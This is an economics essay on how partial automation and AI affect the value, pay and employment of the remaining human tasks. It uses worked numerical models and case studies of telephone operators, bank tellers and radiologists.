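For most tasks, a machine must cover its rent through better or cheaper output, but automating the last human task also saves the worker's entire wage. In the three-task example, the worker does the last task at a quality of 3. A machine of the same quality would add nothing to output, but renting it would still pay if the wage were above 2.8.

Imas and a co-author build on this to argue that firms will invest most in automating jobs with few tasks. They call the number of tasks in a job its dimensionality. In their example, automating a task costs $10 million in software, training and integration. The firm still needs the worker if the job has nineteen other tasks that machines cannot do, but not if the automated task was the only one left.

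Suppose a firm employs 200 people in the job at $80,000 each, a wage bill of $16 million a year. Automating one of twenty equal tasks frees 5 percent of their time, worth $800,000 a year, so a $10 million investment takes twelve and a half years to pay back. If only one task remains, automating it saves the full $16 million a year, and the same investment pays back in under eight months.

But this comparison assumes that the firm kept all 200 people while machines took over the first nineteen tasks. If it had instead cut ten people for each task it automated, only ten would be left to do the last one, and automating it would save $800,000, the same as any other. The extra incentive exists only where workers have put their freed time into the remaining tasks, as they do under the focus mechanism. In that case they have also become much better at the last task, so the machine has to be better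 to replace them. Whether the firm automates the last task depends on whether the wages it would save grow faster than the quality it would lose.

Imas and a co-author argue that truck drivers' jobs are at greater risk than management consultants', even though exposure indices rate consultants as highly exposed to AI and truckers as much less so. A long-haul trucker's job is mostly one task, driving safely from one place to another, while other people handle the logistics and loading. Around 3 million Americans drive trucks, and companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks commercially on a limited set of routes. A consultant does research, data analysis, slides, strategy, team coordination and client work. AI may do a first draft of the analysis and slides, but the firm still needs the consultant for the rest.

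I think the conclusion is probably right, but counting tasks does not quite establish it.

 

A driver also inspects the truck, secures the load, refuels and copes with burst tyres, so a detailed list of the driver's tasks can be as long as the consultant's. But trucking is vulnerable because a haulage firm could give most of these other tasks to depot staff. A consultancy would find it much harder to hand its client meetings to somebody who had never seen the analysis.

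A reader commenting on the essay inferred that if firms hold back until only one task is left, jobs with many tasks will look safer and safer and then disappear very quickly, while jobs made of separable tasks will shrink at a steady and fairly predictable pace. This is another case of bundled adoption, but the reason for the sudden change is the saved wage rather than the extra output.

### Tasks that come apart and tasks that do not

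*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) centres on the cost of separating tasks. In its model of a job with two tasks, AI can either help with one while a person keeps both, or do that task alone and leave the other to a person. If the tasks are cheap to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes one task and the job gets narrower. Employment can then fall if customers do not buy much more as the product gets cheaper. If the tasks are expensive to separate (a strong bundle), AI improves the person's work but the person keeps the whole job.

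According to Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, a short summary of the three economists' work, a bundle is strong when one person has to accept liability for all the tasks, when doing one task makes a person better at another, or when all the tasks need the same background knowledge. Radiology has at least two of these features. A radiologist looks for abnormalities, checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, tells the other doctors and signs the report. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, which draws on the economists' book *Messy Jobs*, calls reading a scan a task and radiology a job. Coy's review of the book, *May Your Job Be Messy*, adds nurses and store managers, whose thinking is hard to separate from their physical and social work.

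A bundle can weaken, though, if legislators change who is liable or if better records or software pass on background knowledge. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how firms divide tasks into jobs. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so having an expert do simple work is wasteful. But if the firm gives that work to someone else, that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew.

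Suppose a senior lawyer costs $200 an hour and a junior $50, and a routine task takes either of them an hour. The task costs $200 if the senior does it. If the junior does it, the firm pays $50 for the task, $100 for two hours of reading the file and $100 for half an hour of the senior's time to explain it, or $250 in all. The senior should keep the task. If software then summarises the file and cuts the junior's reading to half an hour, the total falls to $175 and the firm should move the task to the junior, so the software changes both jobs without doing the task itself.

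Gans finds that the effect of automating a task depends on who can run the machine. A machine with standardised inputs and outputs tends to split the job, because anybody can use it, while one that works well only for somebody who knows the background tends to widen that person's job. This complicates the idea that a strong bundle protects workers. If only the senior lawyer knows what to look for in an AI document review, the senior's job grows, and the junior who used to review the documents may lose theirs. In the model, boundaries between jobs mostly shift gradually, but they move abruptly when a machine has a standardised interface or when the number of different jobs changes.

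*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff at OpenAI and the online freelance marketplace Upwork, provides some early evidence on how clients combine tasks. It compares job posts that ask for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output with all other posts. The AI-related posts asked for slightly more tasks, 3.35 on average against 3.19. Pairs of tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI made up 8.4 percent of the task pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4 percent in the others. In nearly all of these unusual pairs, clients had often asked for each task separately before.

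These differences are consistent with firms redrawing jobs around AI, but they do not show that automation is the cause. A post can count as AI-related because the client wants a chatbot built, even if no machine takes over any of the freelancer's tasks. Many of the unusual pairs combine an AI task with a traditional one, such as generating a video with AI and then editing it, and clients had less reason to ask for that combination before the tools were good. The difference in the number of tasks is also small, about 5 percent.

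### Whether redesign removes the O-ring link

Splitting a job between workers does not remove the O-ring link between its tasks. In the earlier example of a three-task job with one task automated, a firm with two workers can have each do both remaining tasks for one product, or have each specialise in one task and do it for both products. Either way, each remaining task gets an hour and a half per product, and each product is worth 3.375. The qualities still multiply, but under specialisation they come from two different people, as in Kremer's original model.

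To weaken the link between tasks, a firm has to change the product or the process so that a mistake in one task no longer spoils the rest. It can add a check between two tasks, keep a backup, or find a way to do without a task. Warehouses designed from scratch for machines go furthest in this direction, since no person has to work between the machines. Even there, an order is worth little if the machines pick the right item and send it to the wrong address. Because the redesign has removed the human tasks from the chain, people can no longer gain from better machines there.

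### Ninety years of telephone switching

A redesign on this scale can take decades. AT&T was the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century. More than half of its workforce were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and it replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) ask why a company with its own laboratories, its own equipment factory and plenty of capital took so long to automate one task.

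Much of Feigenbaum and Gross's answer is that the operators' task was tied to almost everything else AT&T did. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who were having trouble. Before customers could dial for themselves, AT&T had to issue new handsets and directories, teach people to use them, and find other ways to bill calls and handle emergencies. It also had to rewire its exchanges, sometimes construct new buildings, and get regulators' approval to change its prices. In large cities callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial with only numbers, so AT&T assigned letters to the numbers. Feigenbaum and Gross call a task like this an integral task.

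They also give a simple model of why a firm may not automate such a task by itself. Each of the firm's activities involves its own task plus the integral task, and it costs less when the firm does both by hand or both by machine. Suppose an activity costs 1 before any savings, a machine saves 0.10 on each task it takes over, and doing both tasks the same way saves 0.15. Done entirely by hand, the activity costs 0.85. If the firm automates only the integral task, it saves 0.10 but loses the 0.15, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65. With ten such activities, the firm's running costs fall only once it has automated the integral task and at least three of the others, and it has to pay for each conversion. In this model, the firm automates several tasks together because mixing hand and machine work is costly, even if task qualities don't multiply and workers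 don't move freed hours to their remaining tasks.

Feigenbaum and Gross reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when cities switched to dial, and matched the dates to census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched before the 1940 census. After a city switched, the number of operators fell by nearly half, and total telephone employment fell by about 30 percent. The numbers of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers, managers and inspectors rose. The remaining operators, who still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, were older on average, perhaps because this work took more experience. In most of these cities everyone switched to dial at once, after two or three years of preparation.

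Interdependence explains the first thirty years better than the next sixty, and even in the early period part of the delay has a simpler explanation. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found that mechanical switches were no cheaper or better than operators, and the machines took about another decade to catch up. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow spread after 1919 mainly to the size of local markets. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, and passes a billion at about 45,000, so operators struggled most in big cities, where machines helped most. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in their sample had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the smaller ones.

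AT&T also faced little threat from competitors that used machines from the start, because a 1913 settlement with the Justice Department had in effect made it a regulated monopoly. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model what happens when such competitors can enter. In their example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. Alone, each has a productivity of 1.8, because the weak skill holds back the strong one. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers reaches 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks would therefore be more productive than either worker alone but less productive than the team.

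In Imas and colleagues' model, employment changes gradually while AI replaces workers inside mixed firms, and can change suddenly when firms made up of AI agents outcompete human ones. A sudden change depends mostly on how well AI agents work together in large numbers, and in October 2026 they thought agents still did this fairly poorly. They present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts. If an all-AI firm becomes competitive, it will not need to rebuild an existing business around its machines, as AT&T had to.

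## When the remaining human tasks gain or lose value

Autor argued that better machines generally raise the value of the remaining human tasks. Even then, the people who do those tasks may earn no more than before, and many may lose their jobs.

### Value, pay, employment and labour's share

People discussing automation often confuse four quantities: what the remaining tasks add to output, what workers earn, how many people have the job, and labour's share, which is the part of income paid to workers. Suppose a firm pays ten workers $200 a day each and sells their daily output for $4,000. Machines then take over some of their tasks. The table shows three possible results, ignoring the cost of the machines.

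| Case | Sales | Daily pay | Workers | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $4,000 | $200 | 10 | 50% |
| Better product, and many people can do the remaining tasks | $6,000 | $200 | 10 | 33% |
| Better product, and few people can do the remaining tasks | $6,000 | $300 | 10 | 50% |
| Twice the output per worker at half the price, and customers buy no more | $2,000 | $200 | 5 | 50% |

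If many people can do the remaining tasks, the work gains value but the firm has no reason to pay more, so pay and employment stay the same and labour's share falls. If few people can do them, pay rises in step with sales. If customers buy no more, half the workers lose their jobs, but the others earn what they did before and labour's share does not change.

A fall in labour's share is weak evidence that pay is falling, because average pay equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that labour's share in the United States fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Output per worker had to rise by only 16 percent over those 32 years to keep average pay from falling.

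Autor and Kausik also argue that the fall in labour's share helped workers, because the automation behind it raised output by more than it lowered the share. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to this fall. I put little weight on that figure, because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the answer changes if capital is counted in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. They also assume competitive markets. If labour's share fell because firms gained market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too.

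### The last human task

The focus model shows how the value of human work can climb for a long time and then vanish. The following example comes from that model, with machine rents left out. A job has four tasks. A worker who spends all four hours of a shift on one task reaches a quality of 4, and machines do the other three tasks at a quality of θ. Output is then 4θ³. The firm could instead automate the last task as well and produce θ⁴ with no worker. The worker adds the difference:

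θ³(4 − θ)

For any θ between 1 and 4, no other division of the tasks produces more than three machines and one worker.

| Machine quality θ | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | What the worker adds | Worker's addition as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 | 25% |
| 3.5 | 171.5 | 150.1 | 21.4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 | 0% |

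The formula multiplies the value of each unit of quality in the human task, θ³, by the worker's lead over the machine at that task, 4 − θ. As the machines improve, θ³ grows from 1 to 64 and the lead shrinks from 3 to 0. When θ is 1, a 1 percent improvement in the machines raises θ³ by about 3 percent and cuts the lead by only a third of 1 percent. When θ is 3, the same improvement cuts the lead by 3 percent, and the two effects cancel. Above 3, the lead shrinks by a larger percentage than θ³ grows, so further improvement reduces what the worker adds.

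For a job with n tasks and a fully focused human quality of H, the worker adds θ^(n − 1) × (H − θ). The slope of this curve is

θ^(n − 2) × [(n − 1)H − nθ]

which is zero when θ = H(n − 1)/n. The peak therefore comes when the machine reaches half of human quality in a two-task job, three quarters in a four-task job and 90 percent in a ten-task job. In jobs with more tasks, the human task gains value for longer and then loses all of it over a smaller improvement in the machines. A worker in the ten-task job would see nothing but gains until the machine was nine tenths as good.

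This result depends heavily on the assumption that the machine improves at the last task as fast as at the others. If its quality at that task stayed at 1, the worker would add 3θ³, which keeps rising with θ and reaches 192 when θ is 4. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about partial automation is over whether machines are also getting better at the tasks left to people.

The other assumption is that customers pay in proportion to the product of the four qualities. If they valued output at the fourth root of that product, the worker would add 0.41 when θ is 1, 0.42 at the peak near θ = 1.27, and 0.22 when θ is 3. The long rise almost disappears, but the fall to zero remains. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate a whole economy in which wages also rise and then collapse, in one case by about 85 percent after machines take over roughly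 80 percent of tasks.

### How the wage is set

The firm will pay at most the value the worker adds over full automation, since above that it does better without the worker. The worker will accept no less than they could earn elsewhere. Where pay falls between these limits depends on bargaining and on how many other people can do the last task.

Suppose the worker in the four-task job could earn 2 elsewhere, and the worker and the firm split the rest of the gain evenly. Pay is then 2.5 when θ is 1, 9 when θ is 2, and 14.5 when θ is 3. It falls to 11.7 when θ is 3.5, and the firm automates the last task once θ passes about 3.97. But if plenty of people could do that task equally well, the firm could hire any of them for 2, and pay would stay at 2 as θ rose. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude only that labour income *can* rise under partial automation.

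Pay falls as machine quality goes from 3 to 3.5, even though the worker's output rises from 108 to 171.5, because the firm's fallback, full automation, improves even more, from 81 to 150. Gans warns that this makes the wage harder to predict once full automation becomes credible. Leduc and Liu's *Robots or Workers* builds the same fallback into a model of the whole labour market, where the option to automate strengthens firms in wage negotiations.

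Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined US survey data with an index of how easily machines could do each job, and found that the threat of automation reduced wages even without adoption. The effect was stronger where more workers belonged to unions. That fits a bargaining explanation, because unionised workers are more likely to earn a wage premium that they could lose. But other factors, such as import competition, may also have reduced wages in jobs that score high on the index.

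A premium also gives the firm a reason to automate sooner. Suppose the worker's pay reaches 14.5 when θ is 3 and a contract stops it from falling. The firm then automates once the worker adds less than 14.5, which happens when θ is about 3.72 instead of 3.97. Economists call pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere a rent. It can come from bargaining, or from employers who pay extra to get more effort, and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) describe how it distorts decisions about hiring and automation. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2023) argues that firms aim automation at high-rent jobs. Displaced workers then lose more than they would in a competitive market, and the economy gains less productivity. The paper reports evidence consistent with this in US data from 1980 to 2016.

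As a machine improves, it can also narrow the gap between two workers and then widen it. Suppose Ana has a quality of 4 at drafting and 2 at advising, while Ben has 2 and 3. Ana produces 4 × 2 = 8 and Ben 2 × 3 = 6. Each uses a drafting machine only if it drafts better than they do. Ben catches up with Ana when the machine's quality reaches about 2.67, and at 4 he produces 12 while she still produces 8. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find that inequality often falls and then rises as a technology improves, depending on how strongly workers' skills at different tasks are correlated.

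### Expertise and who can do the rest

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) models how automation changes the number of people who can do a job's remaining tasks. In the model, each occupation combines expert tasks with generic ones that anyone can do. Workers can do tasks that require less expertise than they have, but not tasks that require more. They must also be able to do every task that machines don't, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation.

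When machines take the easier tasks, the people in the job become more productive and still face little competition from outside, so their pay rises. Once machines take the last expert task, anyone can do the job, so newcomers enter, employment jumps, and pay drops to the level of other unskilled work. The wage curve looks like the one for the last human task, but here workers lose their wage premium because other people can now do the work, even though the machine still cannot do the whole job.

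Autor and Thompson's main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018 their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

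To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks listed for 303 occupations in a 1977 government dictionary of jobs and in the 2018 edition of O\*NET. They scored a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary reading and appear mainly in one subject. "Elasticity" scores high because it appears mostly in economics, while "pernicious" scores lower because, though also uncommon, it appears in many subjects. They used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to match tasks across the two lists. The comparison showed, for example, that file clerks had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computers.

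The scores are crude, but occupations that scored one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018. The method works badly for managers because their vague task descriptions ("prepare plans") make their work look inexpert.

Increases in the number of tasks in an occupation and in their expertise both raised pay, but they had opposite effects on employment. Where tasks became 0.1 standard deviations more expert over a decade, pay grew by about 1.8 percent more and employment by about 5 percent less. Where the number of tasks grew by 10 percent, pay rose by about 3 percent and employment by about 14 percent. More tasks mean more demand for the occupation's workers, which raises both pay and employment. Higher expertise works like a cut in the supply of workers, which raises pay and lowers employment. Occupations varied widely around these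 averages. The change in expertise alone accounts for only about 4 percent of the differences in wage growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth.

Firms may have changed an occupation's tasks because its pay was changing, so Autor and Thompson also ran a test based only on the tasks of 1977. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Their 2026 lecture slides compare accounting clerks and payroll clerks, who earned similar pay in 1980. Losing routine tasks would raise the accounting clerks' expertise score by about two standard deviations and lower the payroll clerks' by about the same amount. Across 300 occupations, relative pay rose in those predicted to gain expertise and fell in those predicted to lose it.

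With the same test, Autor and Thompson find no clear effect on employment until they drop four occupations that shrank dramatically, including telephone operators. They drop these because the model assumes that every job contains some tasks that machines cannot do. But automation also went furthest in these occupations, so the result is weak evidence about jobs that machines may take over completely.

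Average pay may have risen only because less skilled workers left, and Autor and Thompson could not separate this effect from higher pay for those who stayed. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because customers needed no more accounting work, rather than because qualified people were scarce. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility but exclude it from their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price.

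According to the lecture slides, the number of taxi drivers grew by 249 percent between 1980 and 2018 and their pay grew by 16 percent, while employment in other occupations grew by 49 percent and pay by 20 percent. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) reports Autor's explanation, that new technology made knowledge of routes and busy pick-up spots less valuable and let more people do the job. But ride-hailing apps also made it easier to get a ride, so part of the growth in drivers probably came from new passengers.

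### How much more customers buy

The effect of higher productivity on employment depends on demand. Imas and a co-author give the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers buy no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If a lower price brings in enough new customers, it needs more than ten workers.

The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose each worker's output doubles and the price halves. With a constant elasticity, customers buy 2^ε times as much. Since each worker makes twice as much, the number of workers changes by a factor of

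2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 29 percent. At 1 it stays the same, and at 1.5 it rises by 41 percent.

The price halves only if labour is the firm's whole cost and customers get all of the saving. If labour is half the cost and other costs do not change, the price falls by a quarter. Employment then drops by 23 percent even at a demand elasticity of 1.5, and grows only if the elasticity is above about 2.4. Rent on the machines raises this threshold further. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, the price does not fall and employment falls by half.

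Higher pay also reduces the saving. If labour is the only cost and pay rises by a factor of w, employment is multiplied by 2^(ε − 1) ÷ w^ε. At an elasticity of 1.5, pay can rise by 26 percent before employment falls below its old level. If pay doubles, the price doesn't fall and employment halves, whatever the elasticity.

This arithmetic applies when workers make more units. Under the focus mechanism, they may instead make the same number of better ones. If a lawyer uses the freed time to write each will more carefully, and every client still needs one will, the firm needs as many lawyers as before. Better wills may also attract people who would otherwise have gone without. Similarly, Gans uses bank tellers to illustrate how demand can grow alongside the reorganisation of work.

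### Conditions for gains and losses

The table sets out when each quantity rises or falls, and what has to be true for the rule to apply.

| Quantity | Rises if | Falls if | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human task adds | Machines improve but stay below (n − 1)/n of focused human quality | Machines pass that point | Task qualities multiply, customers pay in proportion to the result, and machines improve equally at every task |
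| Pay | Machines take the easier tasks, and few people can do the rest | Machines take the expert tasks, or full automation becomes a good fallback for the firm | Workers can bargain for part of what they add |
| Employment | Demand is elastic enough to outweigh higher output per worker, or newcomers can now do the job | Customers buy little more, or the saving goes into pay or profit | Workers use the freed time to make more units, and some human tasks remain |
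| Labour's share | The total wage bill grows faster than sales | Sales grow faster than the total wage bill | None, because this follows from the definition |

Value, pay and employment can all rise together, but only if the pay rise is small enough. In the calculation with an elasticity of 1.5 and labour as the only cost, employment rises 23 percent if pay rises 10 percent, but falls 5 percent if pay rises 30 percent.

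## What happened in jobs that were partly automated

In the models, partial automation can raise or lower pay and employment, and evidence from real jobs can help show which conditions mattered. Writers on AI often cite two cases. Banks kept employing tellers for decades after the cash machine arrived, but many of those jobs later disappeared. Radiologists are in short supply ten years after a famous forecast that AI would replace them.

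### Bank tellers and cash machines

US banks began installing automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s and added them quickly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. According to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 with a teller.

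Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons why teller jobs did not disappear. ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers. Between 1988 and 2004 the average number of tellers per urban branch fell from 20 to 13, but the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable, because a teller who knew the customers, especially small businesses, could sell them profitable services.

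On these figures, the growth in branches did not quite make up for the drop in tellers per branch. Multiplying 13/20 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so the number of urban tellers would have fallen by about 7 percent. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to keep it level. National counts show growth, but over longer or different periods. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, and some of that rise came before ATMs were common.

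### How much of the growth was deregulation

A column published by the World Economic Forum (2016) attributes the new branches to ATMs and describes the banks' demand for branches as elastic. Chace, in *The ATM automation meme*, argues instead that the growth came mostly from the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which lifted many restrictions on opening branches across state lines. He adds that teller numbers did not rise in the same way in other countries with ATMs.

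The 1994 Act cannot be the whole explanation either. In *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan chart US branch numbers from 1934 and describe nearly half a century of expansion before 2010. They say deregulation enabled that expansion, partly through the bank mergers of the 1980s and 1990s.

Based on Bessen's urban figures, the net effect of ATMs on teller jobs depends on how much of the branch growth they caused. If ATMs caused all of it, they cut teller jobs by 7 percent. If they caused half, the cut was 21 percent, and if they caused none, it was 35 percent. These estimates assume that ATMs caused the whole fall in tellers per branch. If deregulated banks were also opening smaller branches, ATMs removed fewer jobs than this, and may have added some.

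National totals cannot separate the effects of ATMs from those of branching rights, because the two spread together. States relaxed their branching laws in different years, so a better test would compare states that had similar numbers of ATMs but different laws.

There is also little evidence for the other half of Bessen's explanation, that the remaining tasks became more valuable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes tellers' duties as mostly counting cash, taking cheques and recording transactions. Tellers may recommend a loan or a certificate of deposit, but they refer interested customers to other staff. The job requires a high school diploma and brief training. Its median pay was $43,030 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers. If relationship banking did make tellers' work more valuable, the large number of people able to do the job probably held down their pay.

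### Mobile banking and the fall in teller jobs

Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, a fall of 51 percent. He attributes the fall to the smartphone, because ATMs did some of the teller's tasks inside the branch, while banking apps gave customers little reason to go there. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Oks concludes that workers lose their jobs when a new way of doing business makes their tasks irrelevant, and seldom when a machine takes over tasks within the old one.

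Narayanan and colleagues provide better evidence than the timing alone. They sorted branches into ten groups by how readily local depositors moved their money when interest rates changed. Customers who move their money readily tend to be younger, better educated and quicker to adopt mobile banking. In the most recent period, banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year where customers were most sensitive to rates, and less than 2 percent where they were least sensitive. The gap was smaller before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison links closures to the kind of customer who banks by phone, but it does not isolate the effect of the smartphone, because customers who chase better rates are also less profitable.

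Branch closures explain less than half of the lost teller jobs, though. The United States had more than 90,000 branches at the peak and has lost roughly 20,000, or about 22 percent. If tellers per branch had stayed the same, Oks's count would have dropped by about 74,000, but it dropped by 168,000, so full-time tellers per branch must have fallen by more than a third. Some tellers may have moved to part-time work. The rest of the fall is consistent with banks needing fewer tellers at each remaining branch because of fewer visitors and better machines. Task automation had already reduced tellers per branch between 1988 and 2004, but new branches masked the effect on total teller jobs.

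The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025, including part-time ones. That is far below the Ford School's figure for 2010 but slightly above its figure for 1970. US Vice President J. D. Vance has said that there are more tellers now than when the ATM was created. Oks calls this wrong, and it is wrong by his count of full-time tellers, but it may be narrowly true by the broader counts. Either way, total US employment has roughly doubled since 1970, so tellers are a much smaller share of the workforce.

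The Bureau expects another 13 percent decline by 2035, partly because of online banking and partly because of better machines. New ATMs can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, which should "allow workers to focus on only the most complex customer service tasks". This is close to the focus mechanism, but the Bureau expects it to reduce demand for tellers, because each teller can serve more customers and customers do not need more service.

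Schickling (2026), in the Fortune article *Vanguard Chief Economist*, argues that AI's effect on jobs is still in an "ATM phase". Even if he is right, the history of bank tellers offers limited comfort, because employment figures in 2009, when the number of branches per person peaked, showed no sign of the later fall in teller jobs.

### Work that moved to the customer

Economists who count jobs can miss work that has shifted to customers. Frey (2026) argues in *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork* that smartphones shifted bank tellers' work to customers. He compares this with the washing machine, which replaced professional laundresses but left households to do their own laundry. Customers' work is unpaid and their hours are not counted, so measured productivity rises. Frey's column *AI automation anxiety* builds on Oks's point that the bank-teller example offers premature reassurance,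 and suggests that AI will shift more work to consumers.

Customers can also bypass the remaining human task. This threat differs from the one in the focus model, where the firm asks whether a machine can do the last human task well enough. When a customer deposits a cheque by phone, the transaction never reaches the counter, so the teller's skill no longer multiplies the value of the other tasks, even if the teller is better at the job than ever. Telephone callers similarly bypassed operators when AT&T gave them dials.

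When automation shifts work to customers, the effect on them depends on how much of their own time the old service took. Suppose a deposit at a branch took a customer fifteen minutes and a teller three, and a deposit by phone takes the customer two. Paid work falls by three minutes and the customer saves thirteen. Suppose instead that an accountant spent two hours on a tax return and the client spent half an hour gathering papers. If the client now does the return with a chatbot in three hours, paid work falls by two hours but total work rises by half an hour. Frey reports that roughly one in four Americans used AI to help file their taxes.

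Frey also points out that quality may fall in ways the customer cannot see. A chatbot answers the question the customer asks, whereas an accountant may notice a deduction the customer has never heard of. In O-ring terms, the customer has taken over a task without knowing how well they do it.

The ATM was a form of self-service, since customers typed in their own requests. So there is no sharp line between a machine that does a worker's task and one that helps a customer do it. It matters more whether customers still need the worker for something else on the same visit.

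### Radiologists

Demand for radiologists has risen even though AI can now do some of their work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because he expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The Chicago Booth Review notes that the technology did arrive. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, including tools that spot possible tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and draft reports. But the College also calls the shortage of radiologists a crisis, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

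Radiologists' pay has also risen, but only slightly faster than pay in general. Deena Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that their average income was $520,000 in 2025, about 48 percent more than in 2015. Average hourly pay across the US private sector rose by roughly 45 percent over the same decade. Radiologists stayed near the top of the pay scale, but if AI had made their remaining tasks much more valuable, their pay would have risen much faster than other people's.

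Three explanations for the continued demand are on offer, and each would leave different traces.

If the focus mechanism were at work, radiologists would spend the time that AI saves on harder cases or on talking to other doctors, and their diagnoses would improve. A shortage of radiologists is not evidence of this, because a hospital with a month's backlog is more likely to use any freed time to read more scans.

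An ageing population needs more scans whether or not hospitals use AI, and fairly modest growth would be enough to protect radiologists' jobs. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*, timed radiologists in Vancouver hospitals and found that they spent about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time and nothing else changed, each scan would take 18 percent less of radiologists' total working time. The number of scans would then have to rise by 22 percent to keep the same number of radiologists busy, which is about 2 percent a year for ten years.

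Rules that require a radiologist to sign the report prevent the hospital from doing without one. In the earlier four-task example, when machine quality is 3.5, a worker with a quality of 4 at the last task adds only 21.4 units of output, because full automation would produce 150.1 anyway. If the law forbids full automation, the worker adds the whole 171.5. When machine quality is 1, the same rule raises the worker's contribution only from 3 to 4. A signature rule therefore increases the worker's contribution much more when the machines are nearly as good as the person than when they are poor.

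Ageing therefore seems the best explanation for the shortage so far, and the role of focus is unproven. The signature rule probably mattered less when each AI tool did one narrow task, and it will matter more as the tools improve. The slow supply of new radiologists helps keep pay high in any case. Becoming a US radiologist usually takes thirteen years of study and training after high school, compared with about a month of training for a bank teller.

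Researchers could separate AI's effect from those of signature rules and patient age by comparing hospitals in the same state that adopted the tools at different times. These hospitals would have the same signature rules and, if chosen carefully, patients of similar ages.

### Software and the skills that firms ask for

Bessen later tested across many occupations whether automation makes the remaining work more valuable. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) combines two earlier models. The first, from Acemoglu and Restrepo, describes a firm whose machines do some of its tasks. In the paper's simplified version, labour's share of output equals the share of tasks that people still do, so automating a fourth task out of ten cuts labour's share from 70 to 60 percent. The second, from Kremer, contributes the idea that mistakes in the human tasks spoil part of what the firm could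 have produced. In the combined model, automation reduces the labour needed for a given output and raises the return on doing the remaining tasks well.

One historical example is cotton weaving in nineteenth-century America, where the labour needed for a yard of coarse cloth fell by 98 percent. Weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, straighten the cloth and mend broken threads. As machines took over other tasks, each weaver tended more looms, so a slow or careless weaver held up more machinery. New weavers quadrupled their hourly output over about a year of practice. By an engineering calculation, better work by the weavers accounts for roughly a quarter of the fall in labour per yard. Their real pay also rose substantially.

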